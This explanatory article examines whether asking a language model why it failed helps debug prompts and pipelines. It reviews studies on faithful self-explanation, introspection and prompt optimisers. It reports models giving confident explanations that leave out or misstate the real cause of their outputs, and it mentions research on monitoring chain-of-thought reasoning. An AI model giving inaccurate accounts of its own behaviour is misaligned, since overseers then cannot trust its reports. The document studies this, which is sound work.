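# Debugging prompts and pipelines by asking the model why it failed

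## What does it mean to debug by asking the model why it failed?

Developers who build software on large language models often debug it by asking the model why an output was wrong, then changing its instructions to fit the answer. This takes little effort and no special tools, and the companies that sell the models have recommended versions of it since 2025.

For example, a company might receive invoices as PDF files and want the date of each one in its accounts. A program converts the PDF to plain text, sends the text to a language model with the instruction "Return the invoice's date", checks that the reply is a valid date and stores it. One invoice has an issue date of 3 April and a payment deadline of 3 May, and the program stores 3 May. The developer opens the conversation with the model and asks why. The model replies that "the invoice's date" could mean either date. This sounds right,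 so the developer adds a rule ("Return the issue date, never the due date"), runs the invoice again, gets 3 April and moves on.

The instruction in this story is the *prompt*, a term that also covers any system instructions sent with every request. The whole program, from PDF to stored date, is a *pipeline* because it chains several steps, only one of which is the model call. If the model could also look up the supplier's earlier invoices and email the accounts department with a query, it would be an agent, and its *scaffold* would be the code, tools, standing instructions and memory files that let it act over many steps. A *trace* is the recorded text of a run's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs. Here it would include the text that the PDF converter produced, which may differ from what a person sees on the page.

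An *evaluation* is a set of test inputs and a way of scoring the outputs. For this pipeline, it might be two hundred invoices whose dates a clerk has already entered, plus a grader (the code or model that marks each reply right or wrong). The developer used no evaluation and only saw one invoice come out right on one rerun. If the new rule broke the receipts that carry only a due date, nobody would have noticed. A case that passed before an edit and fails after it is a *regression*.

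The model's answer to "why?" is a *self-explanation*, an account of why it produced an earlier output. It is *faithful* if the factors it names did cause the output, so that changing those factors would change the output. If the model blames an ambiguity that was real but played no part in the failure, that ambiguity is a *phantom cause*. Working out which component or step was responsible is *failure attribution*, and the prompt's wording is only one possible cause. The converter may have lost the page header, leaving 3 May as the only date in the text, or the prompt may contain a worked example whose answer is a due date. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a real pipeline that fills in US tax returns from clients' documents. When one of its values differs from the filed return, the pipeline may have misread the document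 or put the right value in the wrong field, the tax software may have carried a figure forward from the previous year, or the accountant may have preferred another entry.

### Three ways of asking

Because the developer asked in the same conversation, the model normally receives the prompt, the invoice text, its earlier reply and the new question, and it writes its explanation from those. But the prompt can be missing. OpenAI's API lets developers put it in a separate instructions field, and according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, instructions from earlier turns are absent when a developer continues a conversation by pointing to the previous response. Unless the developer sends them again, the model explains its failure without seeing the prompt. The reasoning it wrote before its first reply can also be missing. For the newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists several events that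 make the API drop earlier reasoning, including edits to earlier messages and certain changes of model.

A second way is to paste the trace into a fresh session of the same model, which then has only what the developer chose to paste. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) includes a template for this. It gives the model the system prompt and, for each failure, the user's query, the tools called, the final answer (shortened if necessary) and a sign that something went wrong, such as a thumbs-down. It has no slot for what the tools returned or for the model's reasoning. In the invoice case, a log in this format would leave out the converter's text, which was the only evidence that the header had disappeared.

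Developers can also give the trace to a different model, perhaps as the same text the fresh session received. That model did not produce the output, so it has to infer the cause from the record, as an outside engineer would. Whether the original model has better evidence is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. The material the diagnosing model can inspect may matter more than the choice of model. In the tax project, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gets the production trace, the source documents, the predicted values, the finalised return and the pipeline's code. An agent with that much access could open the PDF and see that the header is on the page but missing from the text.

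### Three questions about one fix

The rerun that returned 3 April seemed to settle the matter. It bore on only one of three questions:

1. Is the explanation true?
2. Does the fix work?
3. Does the fix work because the explanation is true?

The first two answers can come apart in either direction, as the invoice case shows.

| Explanation | Fix | How it could happen with the invoice | Does the fix work because the explanation is true? |
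|---|---|---|---|
| True | Works | The wording was ambiguous and the new rule settles it. | Probably, though another feature of the edit may have done the work. |
| True | Fails | The wording was ambiguous, but the supplier labels its issue date "tax point" and the rule does not cover that label. | The question does not arise. |
| False | Works | A misleading example in the prompt caused the error, and the new rule is blunt enough to override it. | No. |
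| False | Fails | The converter dropped the issue date, and no rule can bring it back. | The question does not arise. |

Even on the second question, the rerun is weak evidence. Models are non-deterministic (the same input can produce different outputs), so the old prompt might also have returned 3 April on a second try. Running the old prompt ten more times would show how often it does. The developer also wanted a rule that works on next month's invoices, and checking that requires a *held-out test set* of examples that nobody used to write or choose the edit.

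The third question is easy to skip because a working fix seems to prove the diagnosis. One way to investigate it is an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one part to see what that part contributed. The developer could replace the new rule with "Check the date carefully", which doesn't specify which date to return. If the invoice comes out right just as often, resolving the ambiguity was not what helped. Whether the diagnosis was right doesn't matter to a developer who only wants this invoice fixed, but it matters when the explanation guides later work. In the table's third row, the misleading example is still in the prompt and may keep distorting other fields, while the developer believes the problem was the wording.

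### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI's (2025) prompting guide for GPT-5 describes "metaprompting", the use of a model to write or revise prompts. OpenAI reported that several users had put into production revisions they got simply by asking GPT-5 what to add to an unsuccessful prompt or remove from it. A sample template includes an instruction to answer from the model's "own perspective". OpenAI's evidence is that these early testers succeeded, but it does not name them or report scores. The users also requested an edit rather than a diagnosis, and an edit can be good or bad whether or not the model can correctly explain the failure.

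The GPT-5.1 guide of November 2025 goes further and recommends asking the model for causes. Its worked example is an event-planning agent with a long, rather muddled prompt. The agent searched for venues when a user asked only a simple conceptual question, alternated between writing long essays and refusing to plan without more information, and used miles and degrees Fahrenheit to describe a summit in Berlin. OpenAI advises developers to paste the prompt and a small batch of failures into a separate call and ask for a root-cause analysis. A second call turns the analysis into small prompt edits. The developer then reruns the queries to check for regressions and repeats the cycle as needed.

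A reader can check much of what such an analysis would find in this example. The prompt contains an instruction to write three to six sentences and another to err on the side of completeness. It also contains instructions both to avoid clarifying questions and to pause and ask up to three. Seeing these conflicts does not establish that any of them caused a particular bad answer. The published prompt contains no instruction about units, yet the diagnostic template lists unit mismatch among its sample failure modes and requires the model to quote or paraphrase, for every failure mode, the lines most likely to be causing it. A model that follows the template therefore has to blame unit mismatch on some line of the prompt, even though no line is responsible. OpenAI supplies an example of the resulting patch but no before-and-after figures.

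OpenAI puts more weight on measurement in *A practical guide to building with GPT-5*, which is aimed at startups. The guide calls the model "skilled at metaprompting", but it also tells developers to run their existing prompts against an evaluation first and to change one variable at a time. A team that did both would know whether each edit worked, but not why it did or didn't.

The advice has become somewhat less prominent. In September 2026 the metaprompting section was still in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.1, practically unchanged, but OpenAI's *Cookbook*, the company's collection of worked recipes, no longer listed either guide. The guidance for GPT-6.2, current in December 2026, has no passage on having the model diagnose or revise its own prompt. Instead, OpenAI describes behaviours it has noticed in the new models and supplies a ready-made prompt for each. It has given no reason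 for the change, and leaving the advice out of a newer guide is not the same as retracting it. The practice seems to have become part of larger processes for improving agents. The Cookbook lists a May 2026 recipe for improving agents with traces and evaluations, which *Codex CLI Agent Improvement Loops* (Vaughan, 2026) describes as a closed loop in which traces feed both human and model feedback.

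The tax project, published the same month, is the fullest account of such a loop in use. Accountants correct the pipeline's output, and the system groups repeated corrections into findings. Codex investigates each finding, proposes a change, and runs a targeted evaluation and wider regression tests before an engineer reviews the result. Ambiguous cases go back to the product team. Srinivasan and colleagues report that at launch only a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct, and that within six weeks 86% did. This is good evidence that the loop as a whole improved the product, but much weaker evidence about Codex's diagnoses. Accountants' judgement, engineers' oversight and ordinary new code were also involved during those six weeks, and the report does not separate their contributions.

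Anthropic published its two relevant posts in June and September 2025. The first, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes a product in which several Claude agents research a question together. According to ZenML's summary, *Building a multi-agent research system for complex information tasks*, the team found that Claude 4 models could act as effective prompt engineers, diagnosing failure modes and suggesting improvements when given the prompt and examples of errors. This finding comes from the team's engineering experience with one system.

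The second post, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, has better evidence. It recommends running an evaluation, pasting the agents' transcripts into Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and letting it rewrite the tools and their descriptions. Anthropic did this with its internal tools for the workplace applications Slack and Asana and measured the results on held-out test sets. The rewritten tools scored higher than earlier "expert" versions, whether written by researchers or by Claude. For these tools, that answers the second question fairly clearly, because the fixes worked on new cases. The first question stays open, because the scores could also have risen if Claude misread the transcripts and its changes helped for some other reason.

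Anthropic also cautions that what agents leave out of their feedback can matter more than what they include, and that "LLMs don't always say what they mean." It therefore tells developers to read the raw transcripts and study the statistics on tool calls as well. For example, Claude kept adding "2025" to its web search queries, which biased the results. This was visible in the queries without an explanation from Claude, and the engineers corrected it by improving the tool's description.

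More recently, both companies have been telling developers to remove instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from older prompts, because the excess can add noise or make answers mechanical. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of that text may well have helped the older models it was written for. But a developer who adds a rule after every failure and never removes one will end up with many rules whose effects nobody has measured recently.

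### The case against asking

The best-known warnings are older than most of this advice. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* for One Useful Thing before ChatGPT could search the web. The post lists assuming that an AI can explain itself as one of three ways to get false answers. Mollick had asked a chatbot to assign chess ratings to fantasy characters and then justify them. The justifications were plausible nonsense, unconnected to the process that had produced the numbers. Mollick argues that asking a chatbot to explain its decisions guarantees a lie because it has no way of explaining them, "or even knowing what those decisions were", but admits to still asking.

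One anecdote about an early chatbot is not enough to support a claim that strong, and models have changed a great deal since. The chess example is also especially hard because nothing in the conversation determined the ratings, so there was no text from which to work out a true explanation. A developer's prompt often does contain the cause, or at least some visible possible causes. Still, the main point of the warning applies to the invoice case, because the developer would have received a fluent and sensible answer whether or not the ambiguity caused the failure.

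Mollick's warning is about whether the model's explanation is true, while the vendors' evidence, where they have any, is about whether the fix works. Both could be right, in which case developers would be getting useful edits from false explanations.

### The habit as a program

A developer with one invoice can't run enough repetitions to find out whether that happens, but software now can. Anthropic's *Prompt improver* is a simple commercial version of the habit. The developer submits a prompt, ideally with feedback on what is going wrong, and gets back a revised one. A *prompt optimiser* repeats this in a loop. It starts from a *seed prompt*, runs it on examples and passes the failures to a model, the *reflector*, which writes down what went wrong and proposes an edit. The program usually then scores the edited prompt on a *validation set*, the examples used to decide whether to keep an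 edit. Because every step is explicit, experimenters can change one and keep the others fixed. They can delete the written diagnosis but keep the scoring, swap in a diagnosis from an unrelated task, or plant a known fault in the seed prompt and check whether the reflector names it. They can then score each variant on a held-out test set. Applying the results to the developer's case requires some care, because a reflector typically works from a pasted record of the failures, whereas the developer asked in the original conversation and had no validation set for rejecting a bad edit.

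## What can a model know about the cause of its own output?

The developer with the invoice asked the model that had made the mistake, in the conversation where it happened. This may have an advantage over giving the record to an outsider, depending on what carries over from the first reply to the second.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal states. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step picks one, usually with some randomness, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. A few rounds of this produced "3 May".

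When the developer types "Why did you return 3 May?", the model runs the same process on a longer text, which now includes the instruction, the invoice, the reply and the new question, and generates an explanation that fits that text. No step recorded which words of the prompt made May more likely in the first answer, so the model can't look them up. The conversation doesn't include the probabilities either. If "3 May" had a probability of 55% and "3 April" 40%, the text would be the same as if "3 May" had been nearly certain.

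When a model explains its answer, it can use internal states as well as the text. Serving software normally caches these states for the earlier tokens (strictly, the "keys" and "values" that each layer derived from them), and the model draws on them when it writes later tokens. The cache includes states from just before the model answered, which may hold traces of what drove the answer. But if the server discards the cache and the developer resends the identical conversation to the same model, it rebuilds practically the same states from the text.

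In a fresh session the text is different even if the developer pastes all of it, because "3 May" now appears as a quotation in the user's message instead of in the model's own turn. The states the model computes will resemble the original ones but not match them. A different model has none of the first model's states and must work from the words alone.

The most serious loss is often the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI vendors offer, lists OpenAI's reasoning models as returning summaries instead of the raw reasoning. Anthropic's API has several display settings, but the default for its Fable and Mythos models omits the reasoning. A developer who accepts these defaults may be asking the model about a decision whose main written record was never logged.

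### Causes that show in the text and causes that do not

Because the model's explanation comes from text, it matters whether the cause left evidence there. A *visible cause* is one that a careful reader of everything the model received and wrote could find and recognise as a fault. An *invisible cause* is one that nothing in the text identifies as a fault.

| Cause | Visible? | What it might look like with the invoice |
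|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | Yes | One line of the prompt asks for the issue date and another for "the date payment falls due". |
| Tool error | Yes | A lookup of the supplier's earlier invoices returned "connection timed out". |
| Missing document | Yes, if the text refers to it | The prompt mentions an attached supplier list, and no list follows. |
| Sampling chance | No | The same input gives 3 April on eight runs out of ten, and this was one of the other two. |
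| Sensitivity to format or order | No | The model tends to return whichever date comes last, and this converter puts the due date last. |
| Silent truncation | No | Software cut the text to fit a length limit and left no mark where the issue date had been. |
| Parser fault downstream | No | The model replied "03/04/2026", meaning 3 April, and the next program stored 4 March. |

Sensitivity to order is the awkward case, because a reader can see that the due date comes last but can't see that this made any difference. In the last two rows, the question itself can be misleading. A model asked why it returned 4 March may apologise for a mistake it never made. With truncation, the program may have logged the full invoice before cutting it. A second model reading that log would find the issue date and might reasonably conclude that the first model had overlooked it.

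An agent that can read the pipeline's code, like Codex in the tax project, could find the length limit or the faulty parser, but it can't determine by reading more that a single bad answer was due to chance in sampling.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its actual computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model used parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, a common explanation in the human text that models are trained on. This example doesn't show how common such mismatches are, but it shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from unrelated processes.

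Tracing is laborious, so most studies plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding cues that pushed models towards particular answers, and Chen and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in 2025. Both found that the models' written reasoning often omitted a cue that had changed the answer.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) came closer to what developers do, because they asked for the explanation after the model had answered. Some of their questions came from a multiple-choice exam, with an added cue such as a professor's supposed opinion. Others were Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, with the user's own verdict added as the cue. They sampled each model ten times with the cue and ten times without it. For each type of question, they kept 150 cases where the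 cue had shifted the answer rate by at least 50 percentage points and 150 where it had shifted it by at most 15. They then asked two open-weight models why they had answered as they did, and asked Claude Opus 4.8, which had not produced the answers, to explain the same transcripts. The table gives the share of explanations that attributed the answer to the cue.

| Explanation | Exam: cue mattered | Exam: cue didn't matter | Reddit: cue mattered | Reddit: cue didn't matter |
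|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on itself | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B on itself | 38% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 90% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 91% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

The two Qwen models rarely named the real cause. Opus named it nearly every time, but it also blamed the cue in many cases where removing the cue would have changed little. On the Reddit posts, it gave the same explanation whether or not the cue was the real cause, so half of its diagnoses were wrong. A developer who switches from self-explanation to a stronger outside model may miss fewer causes but get more false alarms.

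Opus did better when asked a narrower question, whether removing the cue would change Qwen3-8B's exam answer. It answered yes in 75% of the cases where removing the cue did change the answer and in only 10% of the cases where it didn't. The Qwen models showed no comparable improvement. The smaller one almost always answered yes, and the larger one almost always answered no. All of these results are with the Qwen models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and neither Qwen model is among the strongest models of late 2026.

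### Mistakes that nobody planted

A planted hint is an unusually clear-cut cause, so Karvonen and colleagues also studied odd behaviour that arose by itself, mostly in response to real users' prompts. An investigator model picked out the behaviour, wrote edited versions of the prompt and ran the target model 30 times on each. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 runs, typically giving 2 to 9. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs.

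The misleading names caused the error here, but Gemma still gave the wrong range about 73% of the time after the investigator added a comment explaining what each input did. A developer could have received a true explanation, added a clarifying comment, and seen almost no improvement from this obvious fix.

The researchers used thousands of such edits to score explanations. They showed a predictor model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Half of the edits did. With only the transcript to go on, Opus 4.8 scored an AUROC of 0.81 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one. So the transcript often contains considerable evidence about the cause, and a capable outside model can use it.

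The researchers then added the target model's own explanation, given as a follow-up in the same conversation. This didn't help for either Qwen model, with any of five predictors ranging from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

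This is the closest available test of the developer's habit of asking a model why it failed, and the results are discouraging. The test is also demanding, because an explanation can be partly right without showing what a particular edit would do, and a predictor that already does well from the transcript has little room to improve.

### Where self-explanations do help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a more favourable result from a similar idea. They gave 18 models yes-or-no decisions on short profiles, for instance whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. They then changed one or two details, using other real cases from the same datasets, and asked five predictor models what the original model would now decide. Each predictor answered once with the original model's explanation and once without it. The score is the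 share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it has gained 9 of the 30 points available, for a score of 30%. Across the 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

Part of the shortfall comes from random sampling. In repeated runs of Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every case could score only 78%, because the model sometimes gave the other answer. The model's explanations scored 36%, so sampling accounts for about a third of the gap between that score and 100%.

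Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these explanations helped when those in the other study didn't because the tasks differed, which seems plausible. A decision about a patient profile depends on a few named features, which an explanation can list and rank. Mistakes in open-ended work can depend on a variable name or the order of a list, which people seldom give as reasons. Debugging is mostly like open-ended work, though a pipeline that sorts customer messages into categories is much closer to the patient decisions. Mayne and colleagues also asked for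 some explanations before the answer, so those explanations could have influenced it.

Other work from 2026 gives qualified support. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and model judges, but how much they helped depended on how the experimenters constructed the changed questions. Explanations also made people more confident. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could name edits that would change their own decisions, and larger models did this more reliably. Guiding the models with a rationale produced smaller edits that agreed better with human judgement but were less faithful. This should worry anyone who relies on a diagnostic template, since a template can make an explanation look better while making it less true.

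### Does the original model know more than an outsider?

If the cached states help, a model should explain its own behaviour better than an equally capable outsider with the same text. The best evidence that a model can use these states comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). Lindsey forced Claude models to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models normally called it an accident, but they more often accepted the word as intended when Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the states before the forced word. Adding the pattern after the word had no similar effect, so the answer depended on states from before the reply, which a pasted transcript would not include.

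The models also made up reasons for having thought of bread. In a related test, Lindsey planted a concept in the model's internal states and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that they could detect a disturbance but not reliably identify it, and tended to name some common, concrete thing instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also reports moderate detection with no false alarms, and traces the ability largely to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Nobody has shown that this carries over to debugging. If it does, a model that says "that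 reply looks wrong to me" might be drawing on real internal evidence even when the reason it gives is invented.

Direct comparisons between models give mixed results. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, against 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Llama's advantage disappeared on the task most like debugging, predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer. Llama scored 74.5% on itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% on Llama.

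Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that two models may differ for reasons unrelated to introspection. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in their random starting point. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probability a model gave each sentence with the model's answer when asked which was better English. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. The researchers acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

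The 2026 studies haven't settled the dispute. Karvonen and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on identical evidence about each other's behaviour and found no advantage for the model predicting itself. They note that Li and colleagues did find an advantage with the same two models in the narrower setting of planted hints. Mayne and colleagues found that replacing a model's explanation with one from another family lowered the score by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other model was stronger. The substitute still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. However, the substitute explanations came from models that had reached the same answer, so the study did not test whether an outside model can diagnose a failed run.

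On balance, the original model may be slightly better than an outside observer at identifying the cause of its output. The advantage was large only when researchers had trained models to predict simple properties of their own short replies. It was small when models explained their decisions, and absent in some of the tests most similar to debugging. A stronger model with a fuller record of the run will often be a better choice for diagnosing a failure.

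### Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike an explanation given later, reasoning that the model wrote before its reply can be one of the reply's causes, because the model generated the reply from text that included the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind that summary, warns that the ability to monitor reasoning in this way may be fragile as training methods and model sizes change.

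Reasoning seems to help with ordinary odd behavior too. When Karvonen and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Opus scored 0.87 from the transcript alone, compared with 0.81 when the reasoning was off. But the reasoning could still give the wrong cause. In one task the model had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, noting that it had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

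In another case the reasoning left out the important decision. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and in 29 of 30 runs the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of the 30 runs, the model didn't discuss how to portray him in its reasoning. Replacing Wilson with a fictional name cut the peace-seeking portrayals to three in 30, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson apparently overrode the request.

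A developer who reads a model's reasoning should therefore not assume that a factor it doesn't mention played no part.

### Which answers can help with debugging

The most useful answers contain claims that the developer can check, such as "line 4 specifies the issue date and line 11 specifies the due date" or "the supplier lookup timed out". Neither claim proves what caused the failure, but both are worth knowing, and any model that can read the trace could supply them.

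Asking a model to list possible causes can also help. Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzling behaviours that other researchers had explained with tools for reading a model's internal states. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Choosing the right guess was harder, and a developer needs evidence from outside the explanation to do it.

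In classification work, a stated rule can be informative because it predicts how the model will classify other inputs. If a model's stated reason for filing a message as a complaint is that the customer mentioned a refund, the model should file other messages about refunds as complaints too.

Answers about the model's own conduct are much less useful than answers about its input. "I overlooked the issue date" and "I rushed" mostly restate the error in the way a person would, and "it was a random slip" is a guess unless someone has rerun the input. If the converter had dropped the invoice's header, the developer would have learned more from "the text I received contains only one date", because that answer would have given them a reason to check the converter.

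## How can a wrong explanation lead to a fix that works?

Models often name the wrong cause for their own outputs, but the edits they suggest can still raise scores on new cases, as they did for Anthropic's rewritten Slack and Asana tools. An edit may help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis behind it. Two studies tested this by deliberately giving a prompt optimiser's reflector false information, and the resulting prompts mostly performed no worse.

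### How ProTeGi works

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, an early optimiser that several later ones build on. They tested it on prompts that sort text into two categories, for instance hate speech or not. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 labelled training examples and collect the errors.
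2. Show the reflector the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four "reasons why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong".
3. For each reason, ask for an improved prompt, then for two paraphrases of it.
4. Take a random eight of the new prompts and score them on labelled examples.
5. Keep the four best prompts and start again from each of them.

From the second round on, four surviving prompts contribute eight candidates each, so the program chooses among about 32. It stops after six rounds.

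Like OpenAI's diagnostic template, the request in step 2 assumes that the prompt is to blame. It asks only for reasons that *could* explain the errors, but the editing template in step 3 presents each reason as established, introducing it with the words "Based on these examples the problem with this prompt is that".

On four tasks with GPT-3.5, the final prompts scored 15.3% better on average than the seed prompts, but only 3.9% better than prompts from a comparison program that generated paraphrases without diagnosing failures and selected among them. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a diagnosis.

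The published examples also show that an edit can be only loosely related to the reason given for it. In one, a user asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project", and the model, using the original prompt, failed to flag this as a jailbreak (an attempt to make an AI system break its own rules). The reflector's explanation was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. Under the new prompt, the model had to decide whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. In the hate speech example, the reason was about sarcasm and indirect language, but the new prompt gave a definition of hate speech without mentioning either.

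A third edit, to a prompt for detecting lies, did follow the model's explanation and told the model to consider the speaker's biases. But it also reversed the labels, so "Yes" meant a lie in the seed prompt but a true statement in the new one. A developer who checked only whether the edit matched the explanation might well have approved it, though a program that scores every candidate on labelled examples would probably have rejected it.

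### The gradient analogy

Pryzant and colleagues call the reflector's reasons "gradients", after the method that engineers use to train neural networks. A network's error on its training data is a single number, the loss *L*. The gradient shows, for each of the network's adjustable parameters *θ*, how the loss would change if that parameter increased. Training moves the parameters a small step, of size *α*, in the direction that lowers the loss:

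θ_new = θ − α × ∂L/∂θ

In the textual version, the prompt takes the place of *θ*. The reflector's criticism describes what is making the prompt bad, and the edit moves the prompt the other way. Later systems added a counterpart of the chain rule, which lets engineers trace an error back through several stages of a calculation:

∂L/∂θ = ∂ŷ/∂θ × ∂L/∂ŷ

Here *ŷ* is the model's output. In the textual version, a model is first asked how the output should have differed, then how the prompt should change to produce that difference.

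Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, worked out what this analogy predicts. Since a gradient depends on the actual errors, edits based on a wrong answer key should make the prompt worse. If the key is wrong in the same way every time, the prompt should gradually learn the wrong answers. After many rounds of editing on a few examples, the prompt should overfit, meaning its score keeps rising on those examples but stalls or falls on new ones.

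The developer who added a rule about issue dates similarly assumed that the explanation had guided the edit towards a better prompt.

### Fabricated errors

The first of the two studies, *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, February 2024), used models that are now very old. GPT-4 wrote prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on four tasks: counting objects, following directions, detecting sarcasm and picking the question that a passage answers. Every method had the same starting prompts and selection procedure, and plain paraphrasing did about as well as reflecting on errors in many of the comparisons.

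They then fabricated errors by flipping Llama 2's answers on all the training examples, and gave GPT-4 a random sample of the results to reflect on as though Llama 2 had really made those mistakes. The resulting prompts were about as good as those from real errors on three of the four tasks, and slightly worse on object counting.

Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was probably making educated guesses from what it already knew about the task, and the written feedback supports this. For the counting task, they had GPT-4 sort the feedback on three sets of errors by topic: real errors from Llama 2, fabricated errors for Llama 2 and real errors from GPT-3.5. The main topics were the same in all three, in similar proportions. One frequent complaint was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one object. This made up 12% of the feedback on the fabricated errors, 20% on Llama 2's real errors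 and 23% on GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 sometimes raised it even when the prompt already dealt with it. From the second round on, more than half of the feedback on a prompt repeated a point from the prompt's earlier feedback.

Repetition alone wouldn't prove this, because GPT-4 may have been right about a problem and repeated itself when the edit didn't solve it. Ma and colleagues also found some evidence that a correct diagnosis could fail to help because the model doesn't follow the resulting rule. When they inserted simple instructions into the prompts, such as including the word "Alright" in the response, Llama 2 followed them less than half the time in most rounds and GPT-3.5 less than 30%.

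They also found that some of the reflection was useful. They took prompts that GPT-4 had revised once or twice after reflecting on errors, and paraphrased them to find better wordings. On most tasks, the best of these paraphrases beat every paraphrase of the original prompts, so the reflection had added content that paraphrasing alone didn't find. The best of these paraphrases also beat the best prompt from the full reflection process, which suggests that GPT-4 often had a good idea but worded it badly.

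### Wrong answer keys

Melcer and colleagues ran a larger test in December 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three datasets: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), arithmetic with made-up operators, and Web of Lies. A Web of Lies puzzle lists people's claims about who is lying and asks whether each of three people tells the truth. Sometimes the clues don't settle whether a person is truthful, and the right answer for that person is "unknown".

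For each dataset, they compared the correct answer key with a wrong one and with none. In the wrong key, each science answer moved to the next option, each arithmetic answer was off by a random amount up to ten, and each puzzle had a random answer. They ran each setting 30 times without selection, so every new prompt replaced the old one. They ran it another five times with selection, generating three candidates per round and keeping the best only if it beat the current prompt on a validation set.

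The wrong key caused no statistically significant drop on any dataset. In two of the six comparisons with 30 runs, the prompts from the wrong key scored slightly higher. Having no key caused a significant drop only on Web of Lies, in the runs without selection.

Melcer and colleagues think that optimisation mostly teaches the format of the task and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, not giving up with "unknown" and being brief enough to fit the length limit. Even a random answer key might teach some of this on Web of Lies, because it shows what an answer looks like and usually marks "unknown" as wrong. This could explain why random answers were better than none.

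The other predictions also failed. After 100 rounds on 30 training examples, the prompts showed no sign of overfitting, and optimizing against a consistently wrong answer key didn't lead to prompts that reproduced the wrong answers. Working through the chain rule in stages did better than asking for a new prompt in one step, but only on Web of Lies and only without selection.

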